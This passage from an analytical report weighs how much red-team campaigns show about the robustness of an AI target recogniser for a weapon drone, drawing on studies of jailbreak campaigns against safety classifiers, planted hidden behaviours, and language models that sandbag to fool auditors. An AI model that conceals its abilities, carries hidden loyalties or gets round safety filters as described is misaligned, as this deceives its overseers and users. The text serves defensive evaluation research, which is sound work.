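*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses timing data to estimate harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. This one concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if its safeguards failed.

Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a novice would ask. Each red-team member then tries to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer grades every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards). For each tester, the developer plots a curve of the number of requests answered against the hours spent. In real use, suspicious users would lose their accounts, but banning testers would waste their time. The developer instead adds hours to a tester's total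 for each ban the tester would have received, and a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account. Finally, the developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours tested.

The second part of the method asks whether the extra time would put people off. For each situation, the expected harm in a year is

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of projects that novices begin in a year, D is the average damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after t days of work, and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep going. The experts estimate p(t) for novices with no assistant and for novices with an unprotected one. The safeguards shift the curve for the unprotected assistant to the right. If a novice needs r answers and gets Q a day, he reaches the same chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days instead of r/Q, where E(r) is the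 time needed to evade the safeguards r times, according to the red team's curves.

Suppose novices begin 20 projects a year, each project needs 200 answers at 10 a day, and a novice who gets all 200 succeeds 10% of the time. Evading the safeguards for 200 requests adds 30 days. The same work takes 100 days without the assistant.

| Situation | Days needed | Novices who persist that long | Successes per year |
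|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 100 | 10% | 0.2 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 60% | 1.2 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 50 | 30% | 0.6 |

The unprotected assistant adds 1.0 successes a year and the protected one adds 0.4. Multiplying each figure by D gives the added harm, which the developer compares with a threshold set in advance. Under this method, the developer also commits to correcting a deployment within a month if the estimate is on track to exceed the threshold.

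Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation, "some of which are false", and argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. They assume, for instance, that novices start a fixed number of projects spread evenly over the year, that the projects are independent, and that the assistant affects risk only by saving time. The evidence that the assumptions and estimates are conservative is mostly expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that too much caution would produce false alarms. The final figure is less precise than the red team's hours because a, D and f(t) come from surveys.

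Several of the assumptions fail for a weapon. Projects are not independent if one enemy unit can send a working pattern to all the others. They are not spread evenly over the year either, because an enemy would save a new pattern for an offensive. One successful pattern against a recogniser is enough to cause serious harm, and Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make where a small number of requests is enough.

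The method also requires the red team to have some success. In a clean campaign every tester's curve stays at zero, and a flat line doesn't show where it would begin to rise. Clymer and colleagues consider the curves difficult to extend even when there are breaks, which is one reason they recommend testing continuously, perhaps through a programme that pays outsiders for successful attacks. For a clean campaign, an official would have to use the constant-rate bound instead and enter one break per 1,068 hours as the worst plausible case.

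The greatest difference is the attackers' patience. In the example, safeguards reduce harm only because some novices give up between day 20 and day 50. If every novice were willing to work for 100 days, all three rows of the table would show two successes a year and the safeguards would appear useless. An army at war is much closer to that case than to an amateur who gives up. Against such an enemy, the red team's hours can be used to estimate delay. At one break per 1,068 hours, eight enemy experts working a combined 320 hours a week would need a little over three weeks on average.

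## Would the team have found a weakness that was there?

The calculation based on hours worked assumes that the team's search could have succeeded. If the eight testers would have missed the recogniser's weakness however long they worked, their 3,200 hours are no evidence about the recogniser. The reply to the sceptics who raised this objection relied on the campaign's detection power, but it also assumed that red teams never break a recogniser without a weakness. Red teams sometimes break systems that an official would be right to accept, and the strength of the evidence from a clean campaign depends on how often they do.

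### How far a clean campaign should move belief

Suppose that campaigns of a certain kind break a share q₁ of weak recognisers and a share q₀ of acceptable ones. An acceptable recogniser need not be flawless. It may lose a tank that someone has wrapped completely in netting, which no crew would do in combat. A clean result has probability 1 − q₁ if the recogniser is weak and 1 − q₀ if it is acceptable. Dividing one by the other gives

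Λ = (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

Statisticians call Λ the likelihood ratio. The official writes his opinion as odds (the probability that the recogniser is weak divided by the probability that it is acceptable) and multiplies them by Λ. If q₀ is zero, the result matches the earlier calculation.

Kaur considers two hypothetical red teams that each break 90% of weak systems. The selective team breaks 10% of acceptable systems, while the indiscriminate team breaks 85%.

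| | Selective team | Indiscriminate team |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean result on a weak system | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of a clean result on an acceptable system | 90% | 15% |
| A clean campaign divides the odds of weakness by | 9 | 1.5 |
| An even chance of weakness falls to | 10% | 40% |
| Clean campaigns needed to bring even odds below 1 in 100 | 3 | 12 |

Kaur measures the evidence in bits, where one bit halves the odds. One clean campaign by the selective team supplies 3.17 bits, while five independent clean campaigns by the indiscriminate team supply 2.92. Random testing can also supply 3.17 bits, but slowly. Evaluators would need about 4,400 prompts to distinguish a language model that answers one harmful prompt in 1,000 from one that answers one in 2,000. A selective red team can therefore be a very efficient source of evidence.

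Under Kaur's rule, the official accepts a recogniser only when the odds that it is weak are at most 1 in L, where L is how many times worse it would be to accept a weak recogniser than to delay an acceptable one needlessly. The last row of the table assumes that L is 100. An official who set L at 1,000, which is plausible for a weapon that steers itself, would need four clean campaigns from the selective team or 18 from the indiscriminate one.

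### Why a record of successes proves little

A red team bidding for work might point out that it broke nine of its last ten systems. Past breaks are a reasonable sign of skill, but nine out of ten estimates q₁ only if all ten systems were weak, and it doesn't estimate q₀ at all. An indiscriminate team, which would break nearly any system, could have the same record as a selective one.

The indiscriminate team's 90% also overstates how often it finds serious weaknesses. Suppose it breaks acceptable recognisers with a trick that works only at ranges where nobody would fire, and the trick works equally often on weak ones. Out of 100 weak recognisers, the team breaks 90, but 85 of those fall to the trick. It finds the serious weakness in only five of the 15 that resist the trick, so its power against that weakness is one in three.

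Scoring errors have a similar effect. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming tool that reported many successful attacks on a language model. Most were refusals that the scorer had flagged because they quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that the scorers supplied with most such tools flag about 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless answers. If one attempt in 100 really succeeds, only about 3% of the reported successes are real.

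For a recogniser, the equivalent error is crediting an ordinary miss to the testers' paint. Suppose the recogniser misses 2% of vehicles at random, because of glare or a dropped frame. The invented campaign counts a break only when the recogniser misses a vehicle twice. With 2,000 attempts, the chance of at least one accidental double miss is 55%, if misses are independent. Requiring a third miss cuts this to 1.6%.

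If accidental breaks are equally common on weak and acceptable recognisers, they cancel out of Λ, so they don't weaken the evidence from a clean campaign. But they make clean campaigns rarer, even for acceptable recognisers. They also inflate an estimate of detection power, because an evaluator who gives the team a weak recogniser may count the recogniser's accidental miss as proof that the team found the weakness.

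### Giving the team a system with a known weakness

A positive control is a system known to have a weakness, and the red team attacks it in the same way as it attacks the weapon's AI. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never publish how often their testers break them, and without that rate nobody can judge how much it means when a team finds no attack.

Engineers who look for cracks in metal already work like this. The Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), a non-binding handbook, covers trials on specimens with both flawed and unflawed sites, and it treats false alarms as well as missed cracks. When a metal part's fracture could endanger a crew, NASA requires inspectors using special methods to show, with 95% confidence, that they detect at least 90% of cracks of the target size. The agency also wants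 a limit on false alarms and recommends 1%.

Under the zero-failure formula, an inspector who finds 29 out of 29 cracks meets the 90% requirement. The same formula applies to a red team that breaks every control it receives. The third column below is based on the assumption that the red team never finds an attack on an acceptable recogniser.

| Controls, all broken | Detection power is at least (95% confidence) | After a clean campaign, an even chance of weakness falls to at most | Hours at 3,200 per control |
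|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 39% | 9,600 |
| 5 | 55% | 31% | 16,000 |
| 10 | 74% | 21% | 32,000 |
| 29 | 90% | 9% | 92,800 |

These hours are as discouraging as those for repeated clean campaigns, but controls have two advantages. Twenty-nine controls measure the team, so an official can use the result for every similar recogniser that the team attacks, while 29 clean campaigns against one build apply only to that build. Controls can also be shorter. A team that finds the weakness in 400 hours would presumably also find it in 3,200, so its power in short trials is a cautious estimate of its power in a full campaign.

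### The test by Zimmermann and colleagues

Researchers who study image classifiers have tried this on published work. When an attack on a classifier fails, either the classifier is robust or the attack is too weak, and the two cases look alike from outside. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, removed the ambiguity by altering the classifier so that a successful attack had to exist. Their test has four steps:

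1. Take an image and a limit on how far an attacker may change each pixel. Make many random variants of the image, some well inside the limit and others exactly on it.
2. Keep every layer of the neural network except the last. Train a new last layer to put the inner variants in one class and the outer variants in another.
3. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every outer variant is now a permitted change that flips the classifier's answer. If it doesn't, skip the image.
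4. Run the original attack on the altered classifier and count how often it finds a flip. An attack that succeeds on at least 95% of images passes. Run a purely random search with about as many tries too, because a test that random search can pass is too easy.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11, and Zimmermann's team broke the other two. In one of these, the original attack found the guaranteed flip for only 4% of images because a coding error let the network's behaviour change during the attack. After the team fixed the error and ran the attack for longer, it passed the test, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell from the reported 60% to 1% or less.

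The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. In one, the researchers aimed an otherwise sound attack at the wrong label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The altered classifier makes no mistakes, so the test could not expose this flaw. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, which made the test too easy. Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a good evaluation, as Zimmermann and colleagues say.

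The flawed evaluations passed the test in 2 of 13 cases, and the stronger attacks that later broke the same defences passed in 9 of 13. A pass was therefore 4.5 times as common for the stronger attacks. With that likelihood ratio, a pass would raise an even chance that an attack is adequate to about 82%. This estimate is rough because it rests on only thirteen cases. The four stronger attacks that failed the test had still broken their defences, so a team that fails a control may still be able to find a weakness.

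Weak evaluations have remained common since 2022. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) still found mismatched models, unverified code and uneven computing budgets in tests of this kind, and introduced a benchmark that ranks attack programs by strength. Evaluations of language models have similar problems. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 recent defences with attacks adapted to each one, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues checked every success by hand to rule out scoring errors. They chose the 12 defences themselves, so the results don't show how often published claims are wrong in general, but the original evaluations clearly had little power to detect weaknesses. *Benchmarking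 Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) similarly describes adaptive testing of defences for AI agents that browse the web as limited in scope.

The eight testers could not run the Zimmermann test themselves because replacing the last layer requires the model's weights. The developer could make the altered model and load it onto a drone for them. But the test relies on a strict limit on pixel changes, and paint and netting have no such limit. The nearest physical equivalent would be a recogniser that the developer has retrained to miss tanks with a certain kind of pattern.

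### What planted flaws leave out

Such a retrained recogniser has a planted flaw. Planting flaws lets testers measure a detection rate, but the method's main weakness is that the rate covers only the planted flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports on a competition in which seven teams' automated systems searched 54 million lines of real software for flaws that the organisers had inserted. Together they found 54 out of 63, or 86%, compared with 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. Because this figure pools seven teams, it is an upper limit on any one team's rate. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws, which would have made the rate 77%, and later corrected the total. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, but there is no detection rate for these because nobody knows how many the software contained.

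Detection rates also depend on the method used to plant the flaw. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and had an automated investigator try to identify each one. They planted each behaviour in some models by training on documents that described it, and in others by training on conversations that demonstrated it. With its best tool, the investigator succeeded in 58% of runs overall and in 83% to 87% of runs on the models trained on documents, which implies about 31% on those trained on conversations. A developer who planted flaws by the method that makes them easier to detect could truthfully report a detection rate of 85% for a team that would miss most flaws that arose another way.

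Weaknesses in a real recogniser mostly arise by accident. In TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, researchers hid triggers in AI models and tested tools for detecting them. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), notes that models often develop similar weaknesses unaided, by learning shortcuts such as associating cows with grass. It calls these "natural" trojans and says an attacker may be able to exploit them like planted ones. It also found that a detection method that worked for images often failed for language, so a team's ability to find weaknesses in one type of system is poor evidence of its ability to find them in another.

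Above all, people can plant only flaws they can think of. Before 2022, an evaluator testing attackers of Go programs would not have planted a blind spot for rings of stones, because nobody knew such a blind spot was possible. A high score on planted flaws is therefore evidence only that a team can find familiar kinds of weakness.

### The rate against sound systems

Accidental weaknesses also make q₀ hard to measure, because a recogniser that its developer believes to be sound may have one. If the red team breaks it, the evaluator can't easily tell whether the team was indiscriminate or the recogniser was weak. Kaur therefore considers q₀ harder to estimate than q₁, and recommends using an upper limit when no estimate is available. This is cautious because a higher q₀ makes a clean campaign weaker evidence. But if the only defensible limit is as high as q₁, the clean campaign provides no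 evidence.

An experiment at the UK AI Security Institute shows how badly a search for hidden weaknesses can go. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one group prepare five language models, two of which concealed their abilities during tests. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the examiners. A second group had 160 working hours to identify the two. It wrongly flagged all three honest models and missed one of the dishonest ones, so the only model it cleared was concealing its abilities. On those figures, an all-clear from this group would have been evidence of concealment. Taylor and colleagues note that their ten models, including five from an earlier trial game, are too few to estimate detection rates.

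A red team attacking a recogniser has an easier job than the examiners in one respect, because it has to demonstrate a break that others can repeat, whereas they had to judge what was going on inside a model. False alarms from misjudgement should therefore be rarer, and most of q₀ will probably come from breaks that work but don't matter in combat. The size of q₀ then depends on the written definition of a break, which the programme controls.

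*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) avoids the need for certified sound systems. Liu and Yang trained eight models to predict outcomes for stroke patients and made three flawed copies of each, planting one flaw in each copy. They gave all 32 models random names and fixed the answer key and the judging rules before the audit began. The auditor, the language model GPT-6 Astra, could only submit inputs and see predictions, which is roughly the access the eight testers have. An evaluator can compare each flawed copy with its original and attribute the difference to the planted flaw, even if the original has weaknesses of its own.

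Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). Its three runs on each model always agreed, so the evidence is closer to 23 successes in 24 models, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. Astra also produced many other reports. A program could check 1,089 of them, and 60% of those failed the check, which was fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, but 15% of the 1,089 described nothing that was in the model. An evaluator who looked only at the detection rate would have thought Astra far more selective than it was.

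### Counting what two teams both find

If two teams attack the same build separately and compare their lists, no flaws need to be planted. This is capture-recapture, which ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a security version in which reviewers find vulnerabilities, leave them unfixed, and see whether a second team finds them.

Suppose that team A finds 12 weaknesses in an early build of the recogniser, team B finds 10, and six are on both lists. Team B found half of A's weaknesses, so if it found half of all weaknesses, its 10 imply a total of 20:

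N ≈ (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

The two teams found 16 different weaknesses, so about four remain. Team A found six of the 10 weaknesses that Team B found, so its chance of finding any particular weakness is about 60%. If a later build had one weakness, Team A would miss it about 40% of the time. If it had three, Team A would miss all of them about 6% of the time.

The method requires that one team finding a weakness doesn't affect the other team's chances of finding it, which is how *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) defines independence. It also assumes that the weaknesses are about equally easy to find. Suppose both teams use the same attack software, which can find 20 weaknesses but not another 100. Their lists would overlap just as before, and the estimate would still be 20 when the true total is 120. This kind of error makes the teams look better at finding weaknesses than they are,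 which is more dangerous for an official than the opposite error.

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* raises the difficulty of telling whether two fuzzer finds share a cause, and this is at least as hard with camouflage. If a judge decided that three of the six finds counted as shared were different weaknesses, the estimate would double to 40. A workable rule might be that two patterns use the same weakness if a repair for one also stops the other.

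The calculation doesn't work for a campaign that found nothing, since both lists are empty and the formula divides zero by zero. An official has to estimate the teams' power from an earlier build that the teams broke, then apply that estimate to the current build. The estimate will be too high, because the developer has repaired what the teams found, and the weaknesses that remain are the ones they tend to miss.

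### What a weapons programme would have to build

To settle the question for recognisers, a programme would need a bank of them, some weak and some acceptable, that red teams had never seen. TrojAI is a partial precedent, since it tested detection tools on models that it kept from the tools' makers, and Reese and colleagues recommend a dedicated AI red team or certification body. For weapons, the bank could contain three kinds of weak recogniser:

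- builds with planted flaws, made in several different ways, each with an unflawed twin
- old builds with real weaknesses that earlier red teams found
- old builds with a weakness of a type that researchers discovered only later, for testers who haven't heard of it.

Only the last kind offers evidence about unfamiliar weaknesses. It would be hard to arrange because news of a new attack spreads quickly, but even a few trials would be informative.

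The testers must not know which recognisers are weak, or they may search harder than they would in a real campaign. The blinding also needs checking. Before they began, Liu and Yang discovered that their tool's error messages would have revealed the layer containing the planted flaw. The conditions must also match the real campaign, because a red team's membership and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tested model's access to tools can all significantly influence the results, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

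A small bank gives only a rough answer. Suppose the eight testers spend a total of 400 hours on each of 10 weak recognisers and 10 acceptable ones, which takes 25 weeks, and break nine of the weak and one of the acceptable. Those are the selective team's rates, and they imply that a clean campaign divides the odds of weakness by nine. But breaking nine out of 10 is compatible with a true rate as low as 61%, and breaking one out of 10 with a rate as high as 39%. At those rates, a clean campaign would divide the odds by only 1.5, the figure for the indiscriminate team. With 50 of each kind and the same proportions broken, the pessimistic factor rises to about four, but the testing takes 40,000 hours. A bank of that size would be worthwhile only if several weapons programmes shared it.

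Kaur's reporting template lists most of what the programme should then publish. For each category of harm, it includes the trial unit (a whole campaign when the search is adaptive), the number of trials and breaks, q₁ and the control used to measure it, q₀ or a limit on it, and the resulting likelihood ratio. It also includes the threshold, the loss ratio and prior odds used to set it, and the strongest claim the design supports. Developers of language models fall far short of this standard. In nine of their public documents, Kaur found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials.

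Unlike these developers, a weapons office would have a reason to keep some of its results secret. If it published that its red team finds weaknesses to printed patterns 90% of the time and to netting 40% of the time, an enemy would know to try netting. The rates for each kind of weakness may therefore have to stay classified, with access for the accepting official. The office could still publish its method, the number of controls and the overall rates so that outside statisticians could check the reasoning.

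## Do the red team's hours stand for an enemy's?

A bank of test recognisers would show how often the eight testers find a weakness in a given number of hours. An enemy will use other people and other equipment, so the official also needs to know how many of the testers' hours equal one enemy hour. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this ratio for a weapon's AI.

### Converting the enemy's hours

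Suppose that an enemy puts twenty people on the problem for eight weeks, which is 6,400 hours. If their hours are worth the same as the testers', the formula A/(H + A), with 3,200 clean hours for H, gives them a 67% chance of a break. Now suppose that they have also read the model's weights from a captured drone, and that this makes each of their hours worth ten. They then spend the equivalent of 64,000 red-team hours, and their chance rises to 95%:

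64,000 / (3,200 + 64,000) ≈ 0.95

The factor of ten is an assumption. The two teams that scored 23 and 19 points on the Common Criteria scale needed 14 weeks without the weights and ten days with them, which is about the same ratio, but those teams and their times are invented.

| Enemy's working hours | Each worth half a tester's hour | Each worth one | Each worth ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5% | 3% | 24% |
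| 1,000 | 14% | 24% | 76% |
| 6,400 | 50% | 67% | 95% |

The factor matters a great deal for the smallest enemy but hardly at all for the largest, who has at least an even chance of success in every column. To hold the largest enemy to a 5% chance, each of his hours would have to be worth about a minute and a half of a tester's time. An official who tolerates a 5% chance could accept the recogniser against a 100-hour enemy whose hours are each worth one tester hour, but not against the same enemy if he had the model's weights.

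A multiplier is also valid only if the enemy is doing the same search faster. An enemy with the weights may instead be able to compute a pattern too finely tuned for anyone to find by trial with paint and netting. No number of the testers' hours would then be equivalent to his, and only a campaign in which the testers also had the weights would be informative.

### Skill, access, computing and rules

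In their safety case for an AI assistant, Clymer and colleagues let red-team hours stand for an attacker's only if the red team's members are more competent on average than the attackers, have competitive resources and have good reason to succeed. The attackers they consider have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, so a developer can meet these conditions by hiring experienced testers. A state laboratory may employ people as good as the eight testers, along with specialists in optics and camouflage whom the red team lacks, in which case the testers' hours understate the threat.

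Motivation also affects how much testers get done in an hour. Clymer and colleagues warn that testers who own shares in the developer may not try their hardest, and that testers get bored. They propose paying contractors a bonus for success and dropping those who do much worse than the others. A red team that wants another contract from the same weapons programme has a similar conflict of interest, whereas an enemy whose tank crews depend on finding an attack does not.

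An enemy with a captured unit has the same access as the testers. If he has only watched the drone from the ground, he makes much less progress in an hour, because he sees at most whether it attacked, while the testers can read a confidence score after each attempt. He might also record how the drone treats different vehicles and train his own model to behave the same way. He can read that model's weights, but the patterns he finds that fool it are useful only if they also fool the original.

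Working hours are a poor measure of computing, because one person directing many AI agents can search more in an hour than one person alone. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes an agent for hacking contests, in which competitors break into systems to collect hidden "flags". Its developers claim that the agent won one contest by taking 41 of 45 flags, and that a specialised model cut the cost of processing a billion tokens (pieces of text) from $5,940 to $119. Against a recogniser, computing helps most when the enemy has its weights or a good copy of it, since a machine can then try millions of patterns without printing any. The enemy must still test the best ones on a real vehicle.

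Finally, the testers follow rules. They may not jam the drone or alter its training data, and range safety limits where and when it can fly. An enemy is not bound by these rules, and can also bribe an engineer. Clymer and colleagues face a smaller version of this problem. Their testers cannot use illegal methods to get around account bans, so they ask experts to adjust the estimate. But an enemy has limits too, since he may have only two or three captured drones and his test site may come under attack.

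Uncertainty about these factors compounds. Suppose the official thinks skill could halve or double the value of an hour, access could multiply it by one to ten, and computing by one to five. The combined factor then ranges from 0.5 to 100, and the chance that an enemy with 100 hours finds a break ranges from 1.5% to 76%.

### Why hours do not add across people

Twenty people working for eight weeks put in the same 6,400 hours as one person working for about three years. But people with the same training tend to start with the same ideas, so twenty who work separately will repeat much of each other's work. Some attacks can also be found only after one person has built up knowledge over many hours, so a hundred people who each spend an hour won't find them.

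On the other hand, more people bring a greater variety of skills. The earlier model shows roughly how large these effects are. In it, half of all qualified teams can break the recogniser, at a rate of one break per 1,000 hours, and the other half never will. The table divides the same 3,200 hours in different ways.

| Division of the 3,200 hours | Chance of a break if every hour is productive | Chance if each team first needs 80 hours to learn the drone |
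|---|---|---|
| One team | 48% | 48% |
| 8 teams of 400 hours | 76% | 69% |
| 32 teams of 100 hours | 79% | 27% |

With one team, the result depends mostly on whether that team has the necessary skill. Eight teams are very likely to include one that has it. Thirty-two teams do only slightly better than eight when every hour is productive, and much worse when each team has to learn the drone first. The calculation assumes that the teams' skills are independent, so it overstates the benefit of splitting up people who trained together.

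An enemy can divide his hours among teams however he likes, and several allied countries could run separate laboratories and share what they find. The official should therefore ask how many teams the enemy has as well as how many hours. A pooled total does not show the number of searchers, which is a good reason to plot each tester's results separately, as Clymer and colleagues do.

### Anthropic's two campaigns

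The closest documented case to the official's problem concerns a chatbot. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, built filters that block user requests and model answers that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It tested the filters with an invited group and then with the public.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the invited campaign against a prototype. Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. It gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal attack that would get detailed answers to all ten. Sharma and colleagues estimated the effort from usage logs, calibrated against the hours that 69 participants reported. The mean estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, but they note that people may have overstated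 their hours.

Participants submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. The campaign was therefore clean by its own definition, but nine reports answered more than six questions to that standard. Another report seemed at first to be a universal attack, but it relied on a programming error that let some text through after the filter had raised an alarm. Sharma and colleagues attributed the error to the installation and not to the filter, which is reasonable for research on filters, but an enemy could exploit a fault in any part of a drone.

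Anthropic then put a protected model on the internet from 3 to 10 February 2025 and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the same work, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal attack.

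The public's one universal attack is very weak evidence that its hours were worth more than the selected testers' hours. The selected testers had found none in 4,720 hours, and the public then spent 3,700. By the fourth view's formula, the second group would have had a 3,700/8,420, or 0.44, chance of finding a universal attack even if the system and the attackers had been identical.

The two campaigns also differed in several ways that could explain the result:

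- **The system.** The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary users' traffic, which would make it unusable as a product. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. That version covered chemical weapons, as the public test did, so Anthropic probably used it there, though neither account states this outright.
- **Feedback.** Invited participants could usually submit a report, learn which answers passed, and try once more. The public had an automatic grader that they could use repeatedly, which Anthropic lists as one reason why its test was easier than a real attack.
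- **The task.** The public had eight questions on one subject, and the invited group had ten on four subjects.
- **The people.** The public test drew nearly twice as many participants, but they spent about 11 hours each on average, compared with about 26 in the invited campaign.

These differences occurred together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. I suspect the change of system mattered most, because a filter that blocks nearly half of everything is hard to get past. Anthropic had reported that the updated version was about as robust as the prototype against machine-generated attacks, so its automated tests did not reveal the weakness.

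A recogniser has a similar setting. If its developer lowers the confidence score at which it reports a vehicle, hiding a tank from it becomes harder, but it raises more false alarms. A red team could find no attack on a drone set to a very low threshold, but that result would be little evidence about the drone in service, where operators have raised the threshold to get rid of the false alarms. The acceptance file should state the false-alarm rate of the build that the team attacked.

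### Later versions and outside experts

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports campaigns against four versions of these filters, using eight questions and rewards of up to $35,000. An attack counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Version | Attempts | Serious attacks | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
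|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours each on average |
| Single filter for whole exchanges | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The last column gives the hours that successful attackers reported spending. These are far below the thousands of hours that a whole campaign takes, because they leave out everyone who failed. An enemy should therefore usually expect to need more than 27 hours, but an official who assumes an attack takes a campaign's full 1,700 hours will be too confident if the enemy happens to employ someone who can find one much faster. The attack that took 100 hours needed about four times as long as the average active participant spent in Anthropic's first campaign, so a crowd of casual attackers could easily have missed it.

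The two-stage filter is the most informative case for an official. Participants in the reward programme made 569,000 attempts and found no universal attack. Expert red-teamers outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's result was accurate, but its participants' attempts did not show what better-equipped experts could do.

The production version also had a clean record, over about 1,736 hours. Cunningham and colleagues present it as the most robust of the four, and it had the fewest serious attacks per attempt. However, if it had been as easy to break as the previous generation, a campaign of that size would still have found no universal attack about 32% of the time. (This treats attempts as independent, which they are not, so it is only a rough guide.)

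Companies still report total hours pooled across teams. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had attacked the safeguards of its Fable model for thousands of hours in total, and that no tester had yet found a universal attack. Without knowing each team's hours and access, an outsider can't tell whether any one team searched deeply.

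### What a crowd of 2,000 finds

Gray Swan AI, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI models, held one with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the contest, in which almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They attacked AI agents, programs that use a language model to take actions such as looking up records or buying goods. In each of 44 simulated settings, the attacker had to make the agent break a stated rule, for example by revealing another patient's medical file.

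Participants made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 language models, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly in every setting. On average, each pairing of model and setting faced about 1,860 attempts, close to the 2,000 in the invented campaign, and about 64 succeeded. The invented recogniser therefore did better than any of these agents. But many people with different ideas attacked the agents, while eight colleagues attacked the recogniser.

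In the contest, attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to work on the weaker ones, and models from the same developer often had the same weaknesses. The organisers collected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. Within 10 to 100 tries per setting, most models had broken nearly all the rules, including two that had not been in the contest. An enemy who cannot get a drone may therefore gain something by practising on a related recogniser, especially one from the same contractor or trained from the same published model. The hours he has spent attacking another country's drone may also help him attack this one.

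### From chat systems to a drone's camera

The numbers from these campaigns don't apply to weapons. In Anthropic's public test, people made about 81 attempts an hour, about 130 times the rate of the eight testers, who made one every 1.6 hours because they had to paint, drape or move something each time. Chatbot attackers also get better feedback, because a grader can judge text at once, while a pattern that works on the bench may fail in rain or at a different range.

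The targets also differ in what counts as success. A universal attack on a chatbot has to work on nearly every question, and Anthropic's campaigns were clean only by that standard. A pattern that hides a tank from one side at 800 metres would be only a partial result by that standard, yet a commander might lose a battle because of it. A recogniser may therefore be easier to defeat, under its own definition of a break, than the clean chatbot campaigns suggest.

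Neither a red team nor an enemy can invite the public to attack a classified recogniser. But the enemy's soldiers are a crowd of a sort, since thousands of crews may improvise covers for their vehicles and copy the ones that seem to work. Their feedback is poor, because a crew that the drone ignored may have been lucky. Still, variety among attackers mattered in the contest, and it probably matters among soldiers too.

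The errors made in chatbot campaigns do carry over to weapons, because none of them depends on the target being a chatbot. The campaigns tested a system with different settings from the one in use, pooled the hours of very different people, and missed attacks that outsiders with better tools could find.

### One target and several teams

An experiment could directly measure how much extra access speeds up a red team. The programme would take one frozen recogniser that an earlier red team had already broken, so there is certainly an attack to find, and recruit twelve teams of similar skill that don't know about the earlier result. Four teams would get only recordings of the drone in flight, four would get the drone, and four would get the drone and the weights. Each team would work under only one of these conditions, because a team that has studied the weights can't forget them. Each would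 work until its first break or for 400 hours. Dividing one group's average time to first break by another's would give the speedup from the extra access.

DARPA's SABER programme plans attacks at several levels of access, which would supply part of this evidence if its teams attack the same target at each level.

Four teams in each group would give only a rough answer. If break rates are constant and every team succeeds, a measured factor of ten would be compatible with a true factor from about 2 to 44. Ten teams in each group would narrow this to between 4 and 25, but could take up to 12,000 hours. Teams that find nothing in 400 hours would widen the range again, and the group with only recordings would probably have the most such teams.

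Further groups could test the other factors. Comparing eight people working together with eight working apart, for the same total hours, would show how far hours worked by different people can be added together. A group with a large computing budget would show how much automation helps. The programme should then repeat the experiment on a second recogniser, because having the weights may be less of an advantage when the enemy can already practise on the published model the developer started from. These experiments can't show what an enemy would gain by bribing an engineer, so the official would still rely on intelligence staff for that.

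## How long does the claim hold?

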